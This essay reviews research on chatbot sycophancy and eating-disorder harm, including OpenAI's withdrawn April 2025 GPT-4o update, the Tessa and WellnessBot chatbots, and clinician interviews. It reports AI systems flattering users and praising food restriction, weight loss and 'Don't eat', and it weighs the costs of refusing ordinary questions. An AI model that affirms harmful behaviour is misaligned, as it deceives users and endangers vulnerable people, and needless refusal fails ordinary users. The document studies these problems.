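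Both papers found high rates of affirmation in the models of the time. In the first, eight models accepted the user's framing in 90% of their replies to personal questions and gave emotional validation in 76%. The figures for human advisers were 60% and 22%. In the second, 11 models responded to 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, including self-harm. The typical model explicitly took a side on fewer than a quarter of the statements. Of the replies that did take a side, 47% endorsed the action. Some of the remaining replies may have affirmed it implicitly.

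Later researchers have criticised what the test used in the first paper, ELEPHANT, counts as sycophancy. According to *FIGS* (2026), the test's validation score flags any acknowledgement of the user's feelings, even when a correct and independent answer follows. Reply B and much of what Bill's therapist told him would probably count as sycophantic by this measure. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) adds that judges of this kind sometimes mistook sympathy for another person in the story for validation of the user. The gap between 76% and 22% therefore partly measures how warm the models were. The framing score comes closer to measuring the problem with the timetable.

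It is also unclear whether this agreement comes from a single disposition. Cheng and Yu's team found that GPT-4o had some of the highest rates of social sycophancy and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the lowest, while an earlier study of factual sycophancy had ranked them the other way round. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed modes of sycophancy inside a model. A classifier given only the model's text identified the mode just 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly. If the modes are distinct, training that removed one kind of agreement could leave the others in place, and a filter that checks only the text would have difficulty telling them apart.

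### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example of this problem in a product is a GPT-4o update that lasted only a few days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained, tested and released it. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on ChatGPT's replies.

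OpenAI considered the user feedback signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse.

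Before release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions. People also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared the results. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

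None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users and were not designed for people sincerely asking for encouragement.

A few testers were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. According to OpenAI, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

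Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to start testing for sycophancy before release and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch.

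Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about training language models, thinks the episode was an error rather than a deliberate attempt to hook users. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), he suggests that the thumbs signal was too easy to optimise, and that engineers tend to trust what they can measure over a tester's hunch. He also relays the researcher John Schulman's point that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes a message also rates the reply. Shapira and colleagues make a similar conjecture. Thumbs-up ratings come from the person who wrote the message, and the invented user would be more likely than an independent rater to reward praise for skipping a meal.

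The episode is good evidence that training can make a chatbot much more agreeable while most of its scores look fine. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs signal in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test that changed only that signal.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the update, describes a test that it credits to Bloomberg. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and it supplied them. Critics of filters can cite this as an extreme case of sycophancy, but so can people who favour filters, because the text openly promoted disordered eating and a content rule could have caught it. The user had also asked for exactly what the chatbot wrote, so the reply could have come from following instructions rather than from sycophancy.

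### Agreement before preference training

If preference training were the main cause, models should become much more sycophantic during it. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this with three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. They checked whether each copy gave up a correct answer under pressure, whether it echoed the user's opinions, and how it scored on ELEPHANT.

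After supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On ELEPHANT, the base models scored between 41% and 53%, the fine-tuned models between 75% and 84%, and the preference-trained models between 74% and 88%. Some of the increase from fine-tuning may just be models learning to acknowledge feelings, which ELEPHANT counts toward the score.

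With the worked example's invented reward and β, a model that already affirmed the user 80% of the time would end up doing so more than 99% of the time. The real models barely changed, so their training must have favoured agreement less strongly than the example assumes, or limited change more strongly.

Yang and colleagues then looked for the source in the training data by measuring how strongly each set of examples activated an internal pattern associated with sycophancy. The four strongest sets in every family came from supervised fine-tuning, and sets written around invented personas tended to score highly. This fits the idea that models pick up some of their agreeableness from role-play, although strong activation doesn't prove that a set of examples caused the behaviour. In the preference data, the preferred replies activated the pattern more than the rejected ones, which gives some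 support to the approval theory.

The study does not fully rule out preference training as a cause. The models were small, and larger commercial ones may behave differently. More importantly, leading commercial models that had already been through preference training generated much of the fine-tuning data. That training could have made them more likely to agree with users, and the smaller models could have learned to do the same from their text. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because it would require training data and intermediate copies of the models that the companies have not released.

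Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, help explain why earlier studies disagreed. They gave 13 open models multiple-choice questions and separated two behaviours. When the prompt contained someone's suggested answer, even base models shifted towards it, and more so for a professor than for an unreliable stranger, so pretraining alone had produced this deference. The models differed more when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every model with further training gave way more often than its base.

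Supervised fine-tuning alone produced this second behaviour. Preference training then reduced it in one model family and made it worse in another. The study covers only factual questions, but both behaviours have plausible counterparts in the conversation about meals. The chatbot might accept from the start that skipping meals is an achievement, or it might begin with reply B and then back down when the user insists that there is nothing to worry about.

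Together these studies weaken the claim that people's approval is the main cause. They leave the case against relying on filters largely intact, because blocking one sentence doesn't remove a habit, even one the model learned from example answers. They do change where developers should look for the problem, and Yang and colleagues argue that the developers who choose the training examples may bear more of the blame than the people who rate the replies.

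The timetable without meals is harder to attribute to training for approval, because pretraining and ordinary instruction-following could produce it without any reward for agreement. In the preference data that Cheng and Yu's team examined, preferred replies contained more emotional validation than rejected ones but were no more likely to accept the user's framing. Yang and colleagues found that base models already accepted the user's framing at high rates.

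Preference training may still fail to correct the problem, since a rater who sees a tidy timetable has little reason to mark it down. The timetable fits the definition of implicit affirmation, but so would many helpful answers.

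## The case that risk depends on who is asking

A weekly timetable without meals would be a good answer for most busy people, who eat when they are hungry. For someone who is trying not to eat, it could make another week of skipped meals easier. Many clinicians think the harm depends on both the reply and the person who receives it, and that no list of harmful sentences could therefore be complete.

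### Tessa

The best-known example is Tessa, the chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) withdrew in 2023. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers built it to deliver a course called Body Positive. Tessa led users through an introduction and eight scripted conversations on subjects such as the thin ideal, critical comments and exercise. The course was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. The researchers excluded women who already seemed to have one from the trial and gave them information about treatment instead.

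The scripted course seems to have helped a little. *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned 700 women at high risk to Tessa or a waiting list. After three and six months, concern about weight and shape had fallen about 0.2 standard deviations further in the Tessa group, which researchers usually call a small effect. The Tessa group also had more than twice the odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder. Depression and anxiety changed no more in the Tessa group than on the waiting list.

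Even then, Tessa's fixed, cheerful replies sometimes praised harmful answers, as Chan's team found when they reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. When Tessa asked users to recall when they had felt best about their bodies, one wrote that they never had, and another wrote that it was when they were underweight. Tessa gave both the same scripted reply, congratulating them on recognising a moment of confidence and offering to help them feel that good more often. Another user, asked for a small healthy eating goal, wrote "Don't eat". Tessa suggested a pat on the back for the hard work.

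The team replaced that last reply with one thanking the user for thinking about the question. Chan and colleagues admit that the new wording stopped rewarding the answer but still did nothing about the plan not to eat. Tessa also treated a harmless message as a sign of risk. One user resolved to stop joining in negative talk about bodies because it was "only hurting myself", and the phrase triggered a crisis module with questions about suicidal thoughts. The conversation looped until the user left.

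These failures weaken the case for filters that supporters can draw from Tessa, because the problems began while its replies were still being vetted. Experts wrote the scripted praise, and it suited most of the answers they had imagined users giving. Whether the praise did harm depended on what the user had just said.

In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, upgraded its system with a question-and-answer feature that could generate new replies. NEDA complained that nobody had told it, but Cass said their contract covered the change. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes a second dispute, about an October 2022 complaint that Tessa was urging people to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass said this text came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it.

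Tessa's audience was changing too. In March 2023 NEDA told its staff and volunteers that it would close its helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used the year before, and turn to Tessa, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* NEDA later said that these were separate decisions and that it had never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection. Still, Tessa's designers had tested it on women who were not ill, and people who were already ill could now easily end up using it.

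Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in recovery from long-standing anorexia, tried Tessa that May. She asked for healthy eating tips and asked whether she could lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder". Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* reports that Tessa answered with an unequivocal yes and gave ordinary dieting advice with numerical targets. Alexis Conason, a therapist who put her patients' questions to Tessa, received similar advice. NEDA announced on 30 May that it had taken Tessa down, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

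Many doctors would give the same advice to a patient who wanted to lose weight. Maxwell accepted that it "might sound benign to the general listener", but said that a focus on weight loss feeds an eating disorder, and that such medical advice had triggered her own as a child. A filter that checked Tessa's replies against public health guidance would probably have passed them.

The Tessa case is weaker evidence that chatbots cannot tell who is asking. Tessa was on an eating-disorder charity's website and Maxwell had mentioned her eating disorder, so the system had relevant information but did not use it. There is also no report of anyone becoming ill from the advice. Maxwell, who was testing the chatbot, saw the danger at once.

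The software had also changed since the trial. In *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, Sharp, Torous and West (2023) warn that results for a scripted chatbot may not apply to one that generates its replies, or even to the same chatbot after an upgrade. Most eating-disorder chatbots still follow scripts, and *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* suggests the publicity around Tessa is one reason.

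### Seven kinds of risk

Winecoff and Klyman conducted 15 interviews, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes, to learn what specialists would notice in a chatbot's replies that existing safety tests do not look for. Most of the specialists were psychologists who treat or study eating disorders, and the others included a psychiatrist, a dietitian and two people who had analysed online communities. The researchers started with their own contacts and asked them to suggest more people.

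They used abductive analysis, which starts with something that existing theories explain badly and looks for a better explanation. The puzzle was that safety tests mostly check for text that openly promotes disordered eating, while clinicians describe subtle influences that build up over time. Winecoff labelled passages in the transcripts, using established ideas about eating disorders where they fitted and inventing labels where they didn't. The two researchers then grouped the labels into seven categories and asked the experts to comment on a draft.

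| Category | What it covers | Why the person matters |
|---|---|---|
| General health advice | Standard guidance on food, weight or exercise | Some people turn guidance into rigid rules, or have needs far from the average |
| Encouraging disordered behaviour | Support for clearly harmful practices | A healthy person and an ill one may ask for the same facts |
| Helping to conceal symptoms | Advice that keeps an illness from family or clinicians | A list of warning signs helps a parent, but a teenager could use it to avoid notice |
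| Creating "thinspiration" | Images or text that idealise thinness | Images of larger bodies can also push some patients to lose weight |
| Reinforcing negative self-beliefs and comparisons | Agreement with harsh self-judgements, and ratings of people | A perfectionist may hear praise for strictness as a demand for more |
| Promoting excessive focus on the body | Exercises that direct attention to body parts or sensations | A relaxation exercise that calms most people may distress someone preoccupied with their stomach |
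| Perpetuating narrow views of eating disorders | Stereotypes about who becomes ill | People who don't fit the stereotype may not recognise their own illness |

Brittany Matheson, a psychologist at Stanford, gave the example of a doughnut, which may be a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but could be the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. Other experts explained that correct information can still do harm because people with eating disorders often think in black and white. Someone with anorexia may treat a description of a "normal" diet as a set of rules.

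Adding a caveat may not solve this. Winecoff and Klyman point out that people with eating disorders often process information about food and weight in a biased way, so they may not read a disclaimer as its writer intended. A user could remember the number and forget the caveat that it does not apply to everyone.

Fitzsimmons-Craft and Maxwell were both among the 15 experts, so the study is not independent of the Tessa case, and some of its agreement with that case is to be expected.

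### Harm that works through tone

The fifth category depends least on facts. It includes sycophantic validation, in which a chatbot agrees with a user's distorted belief, even an unflattering one. Winecoff and Klyman cite psychological research showing that distressed people often seek confirmation of their worst beliefs about themselves, so a model that tends to agree may confirm them.

Suppose a user writes that they ate more than they had planned and have ruined the whole week. A chatbot replies that it understands why they feel they have let themselves down, and that tomorrow is a fresh start. This might mildly comfort someone who overate at a birthday party, but someone with bulimia would take it as confirmation that eating was a failure and that the rule they broke still applies. The reply is sympathetic and contains no advice, so most content rules would not flag it.

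Praise can have a similar effect on people whose self-esteem depends on meeting an outside standard. The experts worried about chatbots that praise productivity or endorse strict goals, because this can strengthen the belief that a person's worth depends on performance. Reply A's compliment on "real discipline" fits that worry closely. Complimenting the same user for revising all night might fit it too, even though that has nothing to do with food.

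Comparing a user with other people is risky too. Some clinicians avoid group therapy for adolescents with eating disorders because the patients may compete over who is the sickest. A chatbot that tried to comfort such a user by saying that others are much sicker could prompt the same competition.

A chatbot can also take part in co-rumination, in which two parties dwell on one person's distress without moving towards relief. The psychologist Richard Lopez described a young person venting while an AI tool mirrors each bleak thought, and thought the tool should "just stop working at that point". That would stop the rumination, but it would also cut the user off at a bad moment, and a therapist would be more likely to redirect the conversation than end it.

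The evidence that chatbots do this is thin. Winecoff and Klyman cite an experiment in which ChatGPT scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after it had processed traumatic stories. This suggests that a conversation's emotional tone can carry over into the model's replies, but not that those replies leave a person worse off. They also reproduce an exchange in which xAI's chatbot Grok encouraged a user to keep dwelling on negative interpretations, but one exchange can't show how common such replies are.

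### Answering a loaded question

Clinicians sometimes respond to the concern behind a question instead of answering it directly. Savannah Erwin, a psychologist, told Winecoff and Klyman that clinicians try not to debate an eating disorder as if it were open to reason. If a patient with anorexia asks why they need so many calories, a clinician might say that the patient sounds uncertain about how to nourish themselves, and ask what nourishing themselves means to them.

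This gives the patient no number to dispute or turn into a rule. It names a feeling tentatively, so the patient can correct the guess, and ends with an open question that brings out what the clinician needs to know before deciding what to do next. Reply B does something similar.

A student who asked the same question for a nutrition assignment would find this answer infuriating. Clinicians can tell that student from someone with an eating disorder by their tone, body language and history. An interest in nutrition is more worrying when it comes with rules that allow no exceptions. Secrecy is another cue, because people often hide an eating disorder out of shame or a wish to keep it.

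Change over time may be the most revealing cue. Patients often lower their goal weight as they lose weight, so a goal that keeps falling is more worrying than a single ambitious one. In children and adolescents, a casual diet or a sudden change in exercise can quickly become extreme.

Risk also depends on the reason for a behaviour. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), whose researchers consulted eating-disorder specialists, contrasts a user who stayed at home because they were sad with one who stayed at home to punish themselves for eating. Both might tell a chatbot only that they stayed at home.

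### What a chatbot could already know

A chatbot can't see a patient's face, but its records may contain many of the other cues. Two studies have tested how much this information changes the apparent safety of a reply.

For *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues asked health and finance professionals to invent clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered general questions that any of these clients might ask. An LLM judge (a language model that grades other models' replies) then scored each answer for safety out of seven, once without the client's profile and once with it.

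The score for the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients, but held steady or rose for the least vulnerable. The researchers then added up to five facts about the client to the question, so that the models could adapt their answers. This did not close the gap, whether they chose the facts professionals thought most relevant or those users said they would be most likely to mention.

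In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the same scoring method to real conversations from the ChatGPT histories that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated. For 5,657 health conversations, the researchers could build a profile of the user from what that person had revealed earlier. Of the conversations that the LLM judge rated low-risk without the profile, it rated about one in four high-risk when given the profile.

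The largest change was in conversations about fitness and lifestyle. They had been among the safest, but with the profiles the share rated high-risk rose by 26 to 30 percentage points in every country. The clinicians would predict this, since fitness advice looks harmless until one knows that the person asking has an ulcer, a recent operation or an eating disorder. In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the user had usually already disclosed the crucial fact. ChatGPT had used such facts to personalise its tone and content without becoming more careful.

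A judge that reads a profile full of troubles may mark down any reply, however good, although the judge also re-rated 6 to 10% of high-risk conversations as low-risk. Neither study measured whether anyone came to harm. Both used the same scoring rules, so they could share the same errors. ChatGPT also may not have had access to every earlier conversation when it answered.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that a chatbot that checks its advice against a user's profile must read and keep more of their health information. They suggest profiles that stay on the user's device or expire. In its 2025 commentary, Psychiatric Times recommended a blunter safeguard: that people with eating disorders avoid AI therapists and companions until safe, specialised ones exist. That advice doesn't help people who do not know or accept that they are ill.

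### Reassurance and agreement in other illnesses

Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) is perhaps the clearest case where a reply that is harmless to most people can harm a particular user. People with OCD have intrusive, frightening thoughts and feel driven to repeat acts that relieve the fear, such as asking for reassurance. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a pan they have washed twice is clean enough to cook with. The chatbot says yes, which is true and kind, but the relief fades and the user asks again an hour later.

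*The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* explains why the true answer can sustain the illness. Reassurance makes the feared event seem less likely and passes some of the responsibility to whoever gives it. The relief is temporary. Because the person has taken a precaution by asking, they never find out that nothing terrible would have happened without it, so the fear returns and they ask again.

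Families fall into the same pattern. A review, *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, cites studies in which more than 88% of relatives accommodated the disorder, for example by joining in rituals or reassuring excessively. Most did so daily, usually to ease the patient's distress. *The Relationship Between Family Accommodation and Anxiety Sensitivity in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Tulacı and İzci Kasal, 2023) found that, among 81 patients, those whose families accommodated the disorder more tended to have more severe symptoms. The study measured both at one time, so more severe symptoms may also lead families to accommodate more.

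Therapists teach relatives to encourage rather than reassure. In the case report *Co-occurring autism spectrum disorder (Level One) and obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a mother says she tells her child Alex not to worry. Alex feels better, "but it doesn't last too long". The therapist explains that promising things will be fine invites obsessive doubts, and suggests praising the effort instead: "You're doing great working through this."

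That sentence is close to reply A. It supports a person with OCD who is resisting a compulsion, but a person with anorexia who is resisting food could take it as praise for the illness. A rule against praising self-control, meant to protect the second person, would deprive the first of useful support.

Even specialists cannot always tell support from reassurance. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* says that research has lacked good definitions of both, and that patients and their families often see reassurance as support. Answering one question about the pan is ordinary help, but a chatbot would have to notice when the question is repeated. It also does not tire of answering, as a relative might.

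Agreeing with a frightening belief raises a similar problem. If a user says a neighbour is watching them, a chatbot might reply that they are right to take it seriously. This is good advice for someone with a stalker, but it could strengthen a delusion in someone with psychosis. The schizophrenia therapists described earlier respond to the fear without arguing about the belief, and it would be reasonable for a chatbot to begin that way with either person.

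People with mania can feel unusually confident and energetic, and may make reckless plans. If a chatbot calls a plan to resign and start a business "bold", it might encourage a cautious person to take a sensible chance but lead a manic person to lose their savings. This example is an inference from the symptoms of mania. Evidence about how agreement affects people with delusions has to come from other sources, including their chat logs.

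### Objections to the clinicians' case

Some of the experts whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed thought weight-loss advice could help certain people more than it harmed them, while others doubted that it ever did. If the doubters are right, a chatbot does not need to know who is asking, and a simple content rule could block the advice for everyone. The clinicians' argument that risk depends on the person is stronger for exercise, relaxation or reassurance, which plainly help many people.

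The study also did not measure how often chatbots make the mistakes it describes. The researchers chose its examples from Claude, Gemini and other systems as illustrations, so they show little more than that such replies occur. Later tests such as *Safer for Whom?* examined how often they occur.

A more serious gap is that the researchers chose not to recruit people for their experience of having an eating disorder, partly because discussing risky exchanges might have upset them. Maxwell had been ill, but she took part as an educator and activist. Specialists see many patients and can spot patterns that no single patient would. But they mostly see people who have reached treatment, and they don't see what happens when someone talks to a chatbot alone.

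In *Private Yet Social* (2024), people with eating disorders used a chatbot called WellnessBot, which often praised unhealthy eating. In interviews, none of them reported any harm, which the researchers attributed partly to the participants' strong trust in chatbots. Because anorexia can feel like part of the self, a patient may well welcome praise that makes the illness worse. But if researchers treat complaints as evidence of harm and the absence of complaints as evidence of misplaced trust, no interview could show that the chatbot was harmless. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure symptoms before and after people use such a chatbot, and this trial lasted only ten days.

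Clinicians can miss vulnerable people, which should also limit expectations of a chatbot that looks for cues. Fitzsimmons-Craft said that providers are far less likely to identify an eating disorder in people from underserved groups. Maxwell, who describes herself as fat, went undiagnosed for 19 years while being advised to lose weight. A model that learned from clinicians which users seem vulnerable could learn to overlook the same people.

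Not everyone will welcome a chatbot that behaves more like a clinician. Specialists consulted for *Food Noise & False Safety* said that some patients whose illness feels like part of their identity avoid traditional care and may seek out AI that does not challenge their beliefs. These patients can easily switch to another chatbot if one keeps answering their questions with questions.

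## The case for affirming replies

Users put off by a cautious chatbot may also stop talking about the problem altogether, which supporters of affirming replies consider the greater danger. Someone who has never sought help may tell a chatbot first, and a cold or suspicious reply could convince them that telling anyone is a mistake.

The argument is against a different reply, reply C, which tells the invented user that the chatbot cannot discuss disordered eating and gives a helpline number, treating someone who made a passing remark as a patient. One can make this argument without defending reply A.

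### Whether validation helps or invalidation hurts

Early experiments found that people who got validating feedback felt better than people who got invalidating feedback. This could mean that validation soothes people, or only that invalidation upsets them. *The Power of Invalidating Communication*, by Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues, separated these explanations by adding a group that got no feedback.

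Researchers gave 90 healthy volunteers three rounds of mental arithmetic that nobody could finish in the time allowed. After each round, volunteers in two groups told the experimenter how the task had made them feel. The experimenter told one group that lots of people had felt the same way, and told the other that nobody else had been stressed or that they shouldn't be so frustrated. The control group typed their feelings into an online form and got no reply.

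The invalidated volunteers' heart rates rose over the session compared with the other groups. They also felt less safe, rating their safety at 3.27 out of 4 on average, against 3.83 for the validated group and 3.77 for the controls. Eight of the ten volunteers who said they would not take part again came from the invalidated group. But the validated group did no better than the controls, who had filled in a form.

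This is good evidence against dismissive replies but weak evidence for adding warmth, because a chatbot that just let people talk might do as well as one that kept telling them their feelings made sense. However, the researchers excluded anyone with a history of psychological disorder, and the stress was mild, so people who are already ashamed may need more than a chance to talk.

*The who and what of validation* offers some support for affirming replies. In the experiment, 126 students imagined being rejected and reported their strongest emotion. They then saw a message for ten seconds saying that 90% of other people had reported the same one. Students who had more trouble managing their emotions got a larger lift in mood than other students when the message validated shame or sadness, and a smaller one when it validated fear. The result is relevant because shame is one of the main reasons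 people hide an eating disorder, but it only concerns a change in mood over a few seconds.

### What keeps people in treatment

People often drop out of treatment for eating disorders. Pannekoek, Byrne and Fursland (2015), in *Finding modifiable predictors of treatment dropout*, report that almost 40% of 332 people referred to a public outpatient service did so. Feeling understood could matter a great deal if it keeps people in treatment.

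A small addiction-treatment trial comes close to testing acceptance without pressure to change. *Dialectical behavior therapy versus comprehensive validation therapy plus 12-step* (2002) compared two treatments for 23 heroin-dependent women with borderline personality disorder, all of whom also received a substitute medication. One group had dialectical behavior therapy (DBT), and the other had a therapy built from DBT's acceptance techniques and attended 12-step meetings.

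All 12 women in the validation group stayed in treatment for the full year, compared with 64% of the DBT group, which supports the case for affirmation. But in the last four months of treatment the validation group's opiate use rose, while the DBT group kept its improvement. The DBT patients, whose therapists pushed for change as well as offering acceptance, also reported their own drug use more accurately when checked against urine tests. Four months after treatment ended, the two groups' test results were fairly similar, and with so few patients all of these differences are uncertain.

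In *The Relationship Between Therapeutic Alliance, Early Symptom Change, and Outcome*, Werz, Tuschen‐Caffier and Voderholzer (2025) followed 173 inpatients with anorexia at a German clinic. Patients rated their alliance with their therapist, meaning how far the two agreed on the goals and tasks of treatment and how strong their bond was. Patients who rated the alliance one standard deviation higher in week nine had about 1.5 times the odds of completing treatment. Ratings from weeks two and five did not predict who would complete it.

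The personal bond alone did not predict improvement in symptoms. Agreement on tasks did, but it explained only 3.5% of the variation, while improvement in the first weeks explained about 19%. Werz and colleagues conclude that therapists can be directive about eating and weight gain without ruining the relationship. This counts against the idea that patients with anorexia will tolerate only agreement. Still, these patients had entered a clinic voluntarily and saw a therapist twice a week, whereas someone telling a chatbot about a busy week has not agreed to treatment and can close the window.

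The evidence that coldness does harm comes mostly from patients' own accounts. *Perceived clinician stigma and its impact on eating disorder treatment experiences*, a systematic review, found nine studies in which patients linked clinicians' stigma to how they engaged with treatment. Patients said the stigma made them less open about symptoms and less likely to stick with treatment. One woman felt her therapist was checking her statements against a typical profile. When something didn't fit, the therapist said, "No, because anorexics don't do that." A chatbot working from a rigid description of the illness could easily make the same mistake.

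In *A qualitative study of lived experience perspectives and experiences*, patients said that specialist clinicians made them feel validated and safe. They often credited the specialists' understanding of eating disorders, so praise is not the obvious remedy.

### Why people seek out communities that do not judge them

Krueger, Osler and Roberts (2023), in *Loneliness and Absence in Psychopathology*, argue that people with anorexia often join pro-anorexia communities because they are lonely. They use "loneliness" to mean the feeling that friendship, understanding and recognition exist but are out of reach. Anorexia can cause this feeling because much of social life involves food and because other people start to see only the illness. One patient recalled feeling like "the loneliest person on the planet" while everyone told her what was wrong with her.

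Other members say the people around them don't understand them, and fear that asking for advice elsewhere will get them hospitalised or shunned. One said she first visited the sites for tips but now went mainly to get and give support. Krueger and colleagues take this need seriously, but add that a community that recognises someone as anorexic can also strengthen that identity and help keep the illness going.

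Platforms that close such communities remove the support along with the harmful material. Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020) spent two years observing these spaces for *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* and interviewed 20 adults with eating disorders who had lost posts, accounts or whole communities. Some used "pro-ED" to mean supporting people who have eating disorders, not the disorders themselves. One interviewee, Marie, said she did not want help at the moment and needed somewhere to vent.

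Andrea lost the posts she had used as a diary. Early in recovery, she had reread them and seen that her obsessive thoughts about weighing herself had become less frequent. She also lost the advice that members of r/ProED, a banned Reddit forum, had written for days when someone felt unable to eat or was about to binge. Dani lost the people on Tumblr who used to tell her she wasn't alone. She became depressed, and afterwards mostly read other people's posts without writing any.

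Grace was trying to regain weight when Instagram removed a selfie because she looked too thin. She felt "unworthy to be seen". A former member of r/ProED wrote that they had been trying to recover and that the subreddit's ban made them want to purge.

Marie's experience is the closest to reply C. MyFitnessPal, an app for tracking food and exercise, closed the account she had used for nearly a decade and gave her a helpline number. She took the message to mean "Now please go away... Stop having an eating disorder." She added that an account ban would not make her stop having one.

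Feuston and colleagues interviewed only people who had lost something through the removals, so they could not weigh these losses against any benefit to the people protected. Some members worried that posts could harm others. One Tumblr user was nervous that hers would "mess up some other kid", and images idealising thinness appeared in the same places as advice on coping. Nobody else reads a private conversation with a chatbot, which removes one reason for restricting it but does not show that the replies are good for the user.

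### WellnessBot

The WellnessBot trial in *Private Yet Social* examines that question in more detail than the other studies here. The researchers recruited 26 women aged 18 to 38 from online support communities and gave them the chatbot for ten days. Sixteen had bulimia, six had binge-eating disorder and four had anorexia. Half had a formal diagnosis.

WellnessBot ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, with instructions to act as a mentor. Each woman first wrote a plan listing her goals, her warning signs and what had helped her before. If a goal looked risky, such as losing weight, the researchers asked for changes. The software checked every message for those warning signs and, if it found one, suggested a coping strategy from her own list. It could look up earlier conversations. It also asked about her day at nine each evening, unless she was already chatting.

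Two researchers read the conversations daily, ready to intervene if WellnessBot encouraged self-harm or put a life at risk, which it never did. They left lesser mistakes uncorrected to see how the women would react, then explained the mistakes to them in interviews afterwards.

Many of the women liked that the chatbot was not a person. One said that she had to choose her words carefully with a counsellor, whereas a robot had no feelings to consider. Another valued a conversation that was only about her, because support groups led her to compare herself with other members. She wrote about her illness on seven of the ten days. When she described a day when her wish to die had grown stronger, WellnessBot suggested a counselling centre or a crisis line. Twelve women thought of the chatbot as a friend, nine as a professional and five as a teacher.

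Most of the harmful replies were warm. WellnessBot congratulated a woman whose weight had dropped since the day before and urged her to keep going. It comforted another, who thought she had overeaten, by saying that everything except the cookie was nutritious. It told a third that being picky about food was a good habit. It also agreed with a woman who angrily decided to stop dealing with her family conflict, which she had named as the root of her illness.

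The most telling case is a woman with anorexia whom the paper calls P19. She wrote that she had wanted more snacks but limited herself, and that this was stressing her out. WellnessBot told her she had done a great job holding back. This is reply A, sent to someone whose illness it could worsen. Yet WellnessBot also suggested that P19 talk to her husband. She did, and he offered to help and looked into hospital treatment. The couple began reading the conversations together, and she said the conversations had helped her decide to eat more next time.

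The researchers had warned the women that WellnessBot could give harmful advice, but none of the women questioned any of its answers, in conversation or in the interviews. One assumed that the chatbot's data must include the experiences of people who had recovered. P19 had come to rely on the chatbot more than on Google.

Of the 25 women who answered the final questions, 20 rated WellnessBot helpful or very helpful and 22 wanted to keep using chatbots like it. The group's scores on a questionnaire about how they saw their illness improved by a medium-to-large amount (r = 0.41). They became more confident in treatment and less concerned about their condition.

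The researchers count the fall in concern as a benefit, but it could be a bad sign, because a chatbot that praises restriction could strengthen a user's belief that the problem is not serious enough to need help. The study also had no comparison group. It does show convincingly that women with eating disorders will confide in a warm chatbot, and that they may not notice when its warm replies are harmful.

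### Ordinary questions and adult users

Most people who ask a chatbot about food do not have an eating disorder. *Private Yet Social* cites an estimate that 7.8% of people worldwide had one by 2018. Even if those people asked about food ten times as often as everyone else, more than half of the questions would come from people without an eating disorder. A chatbot that refused all these questions would mostly turn away people such as cooks, athletes and those who had missed a meal. It would also fail people in recovery, who may need to ask about food to eat more.

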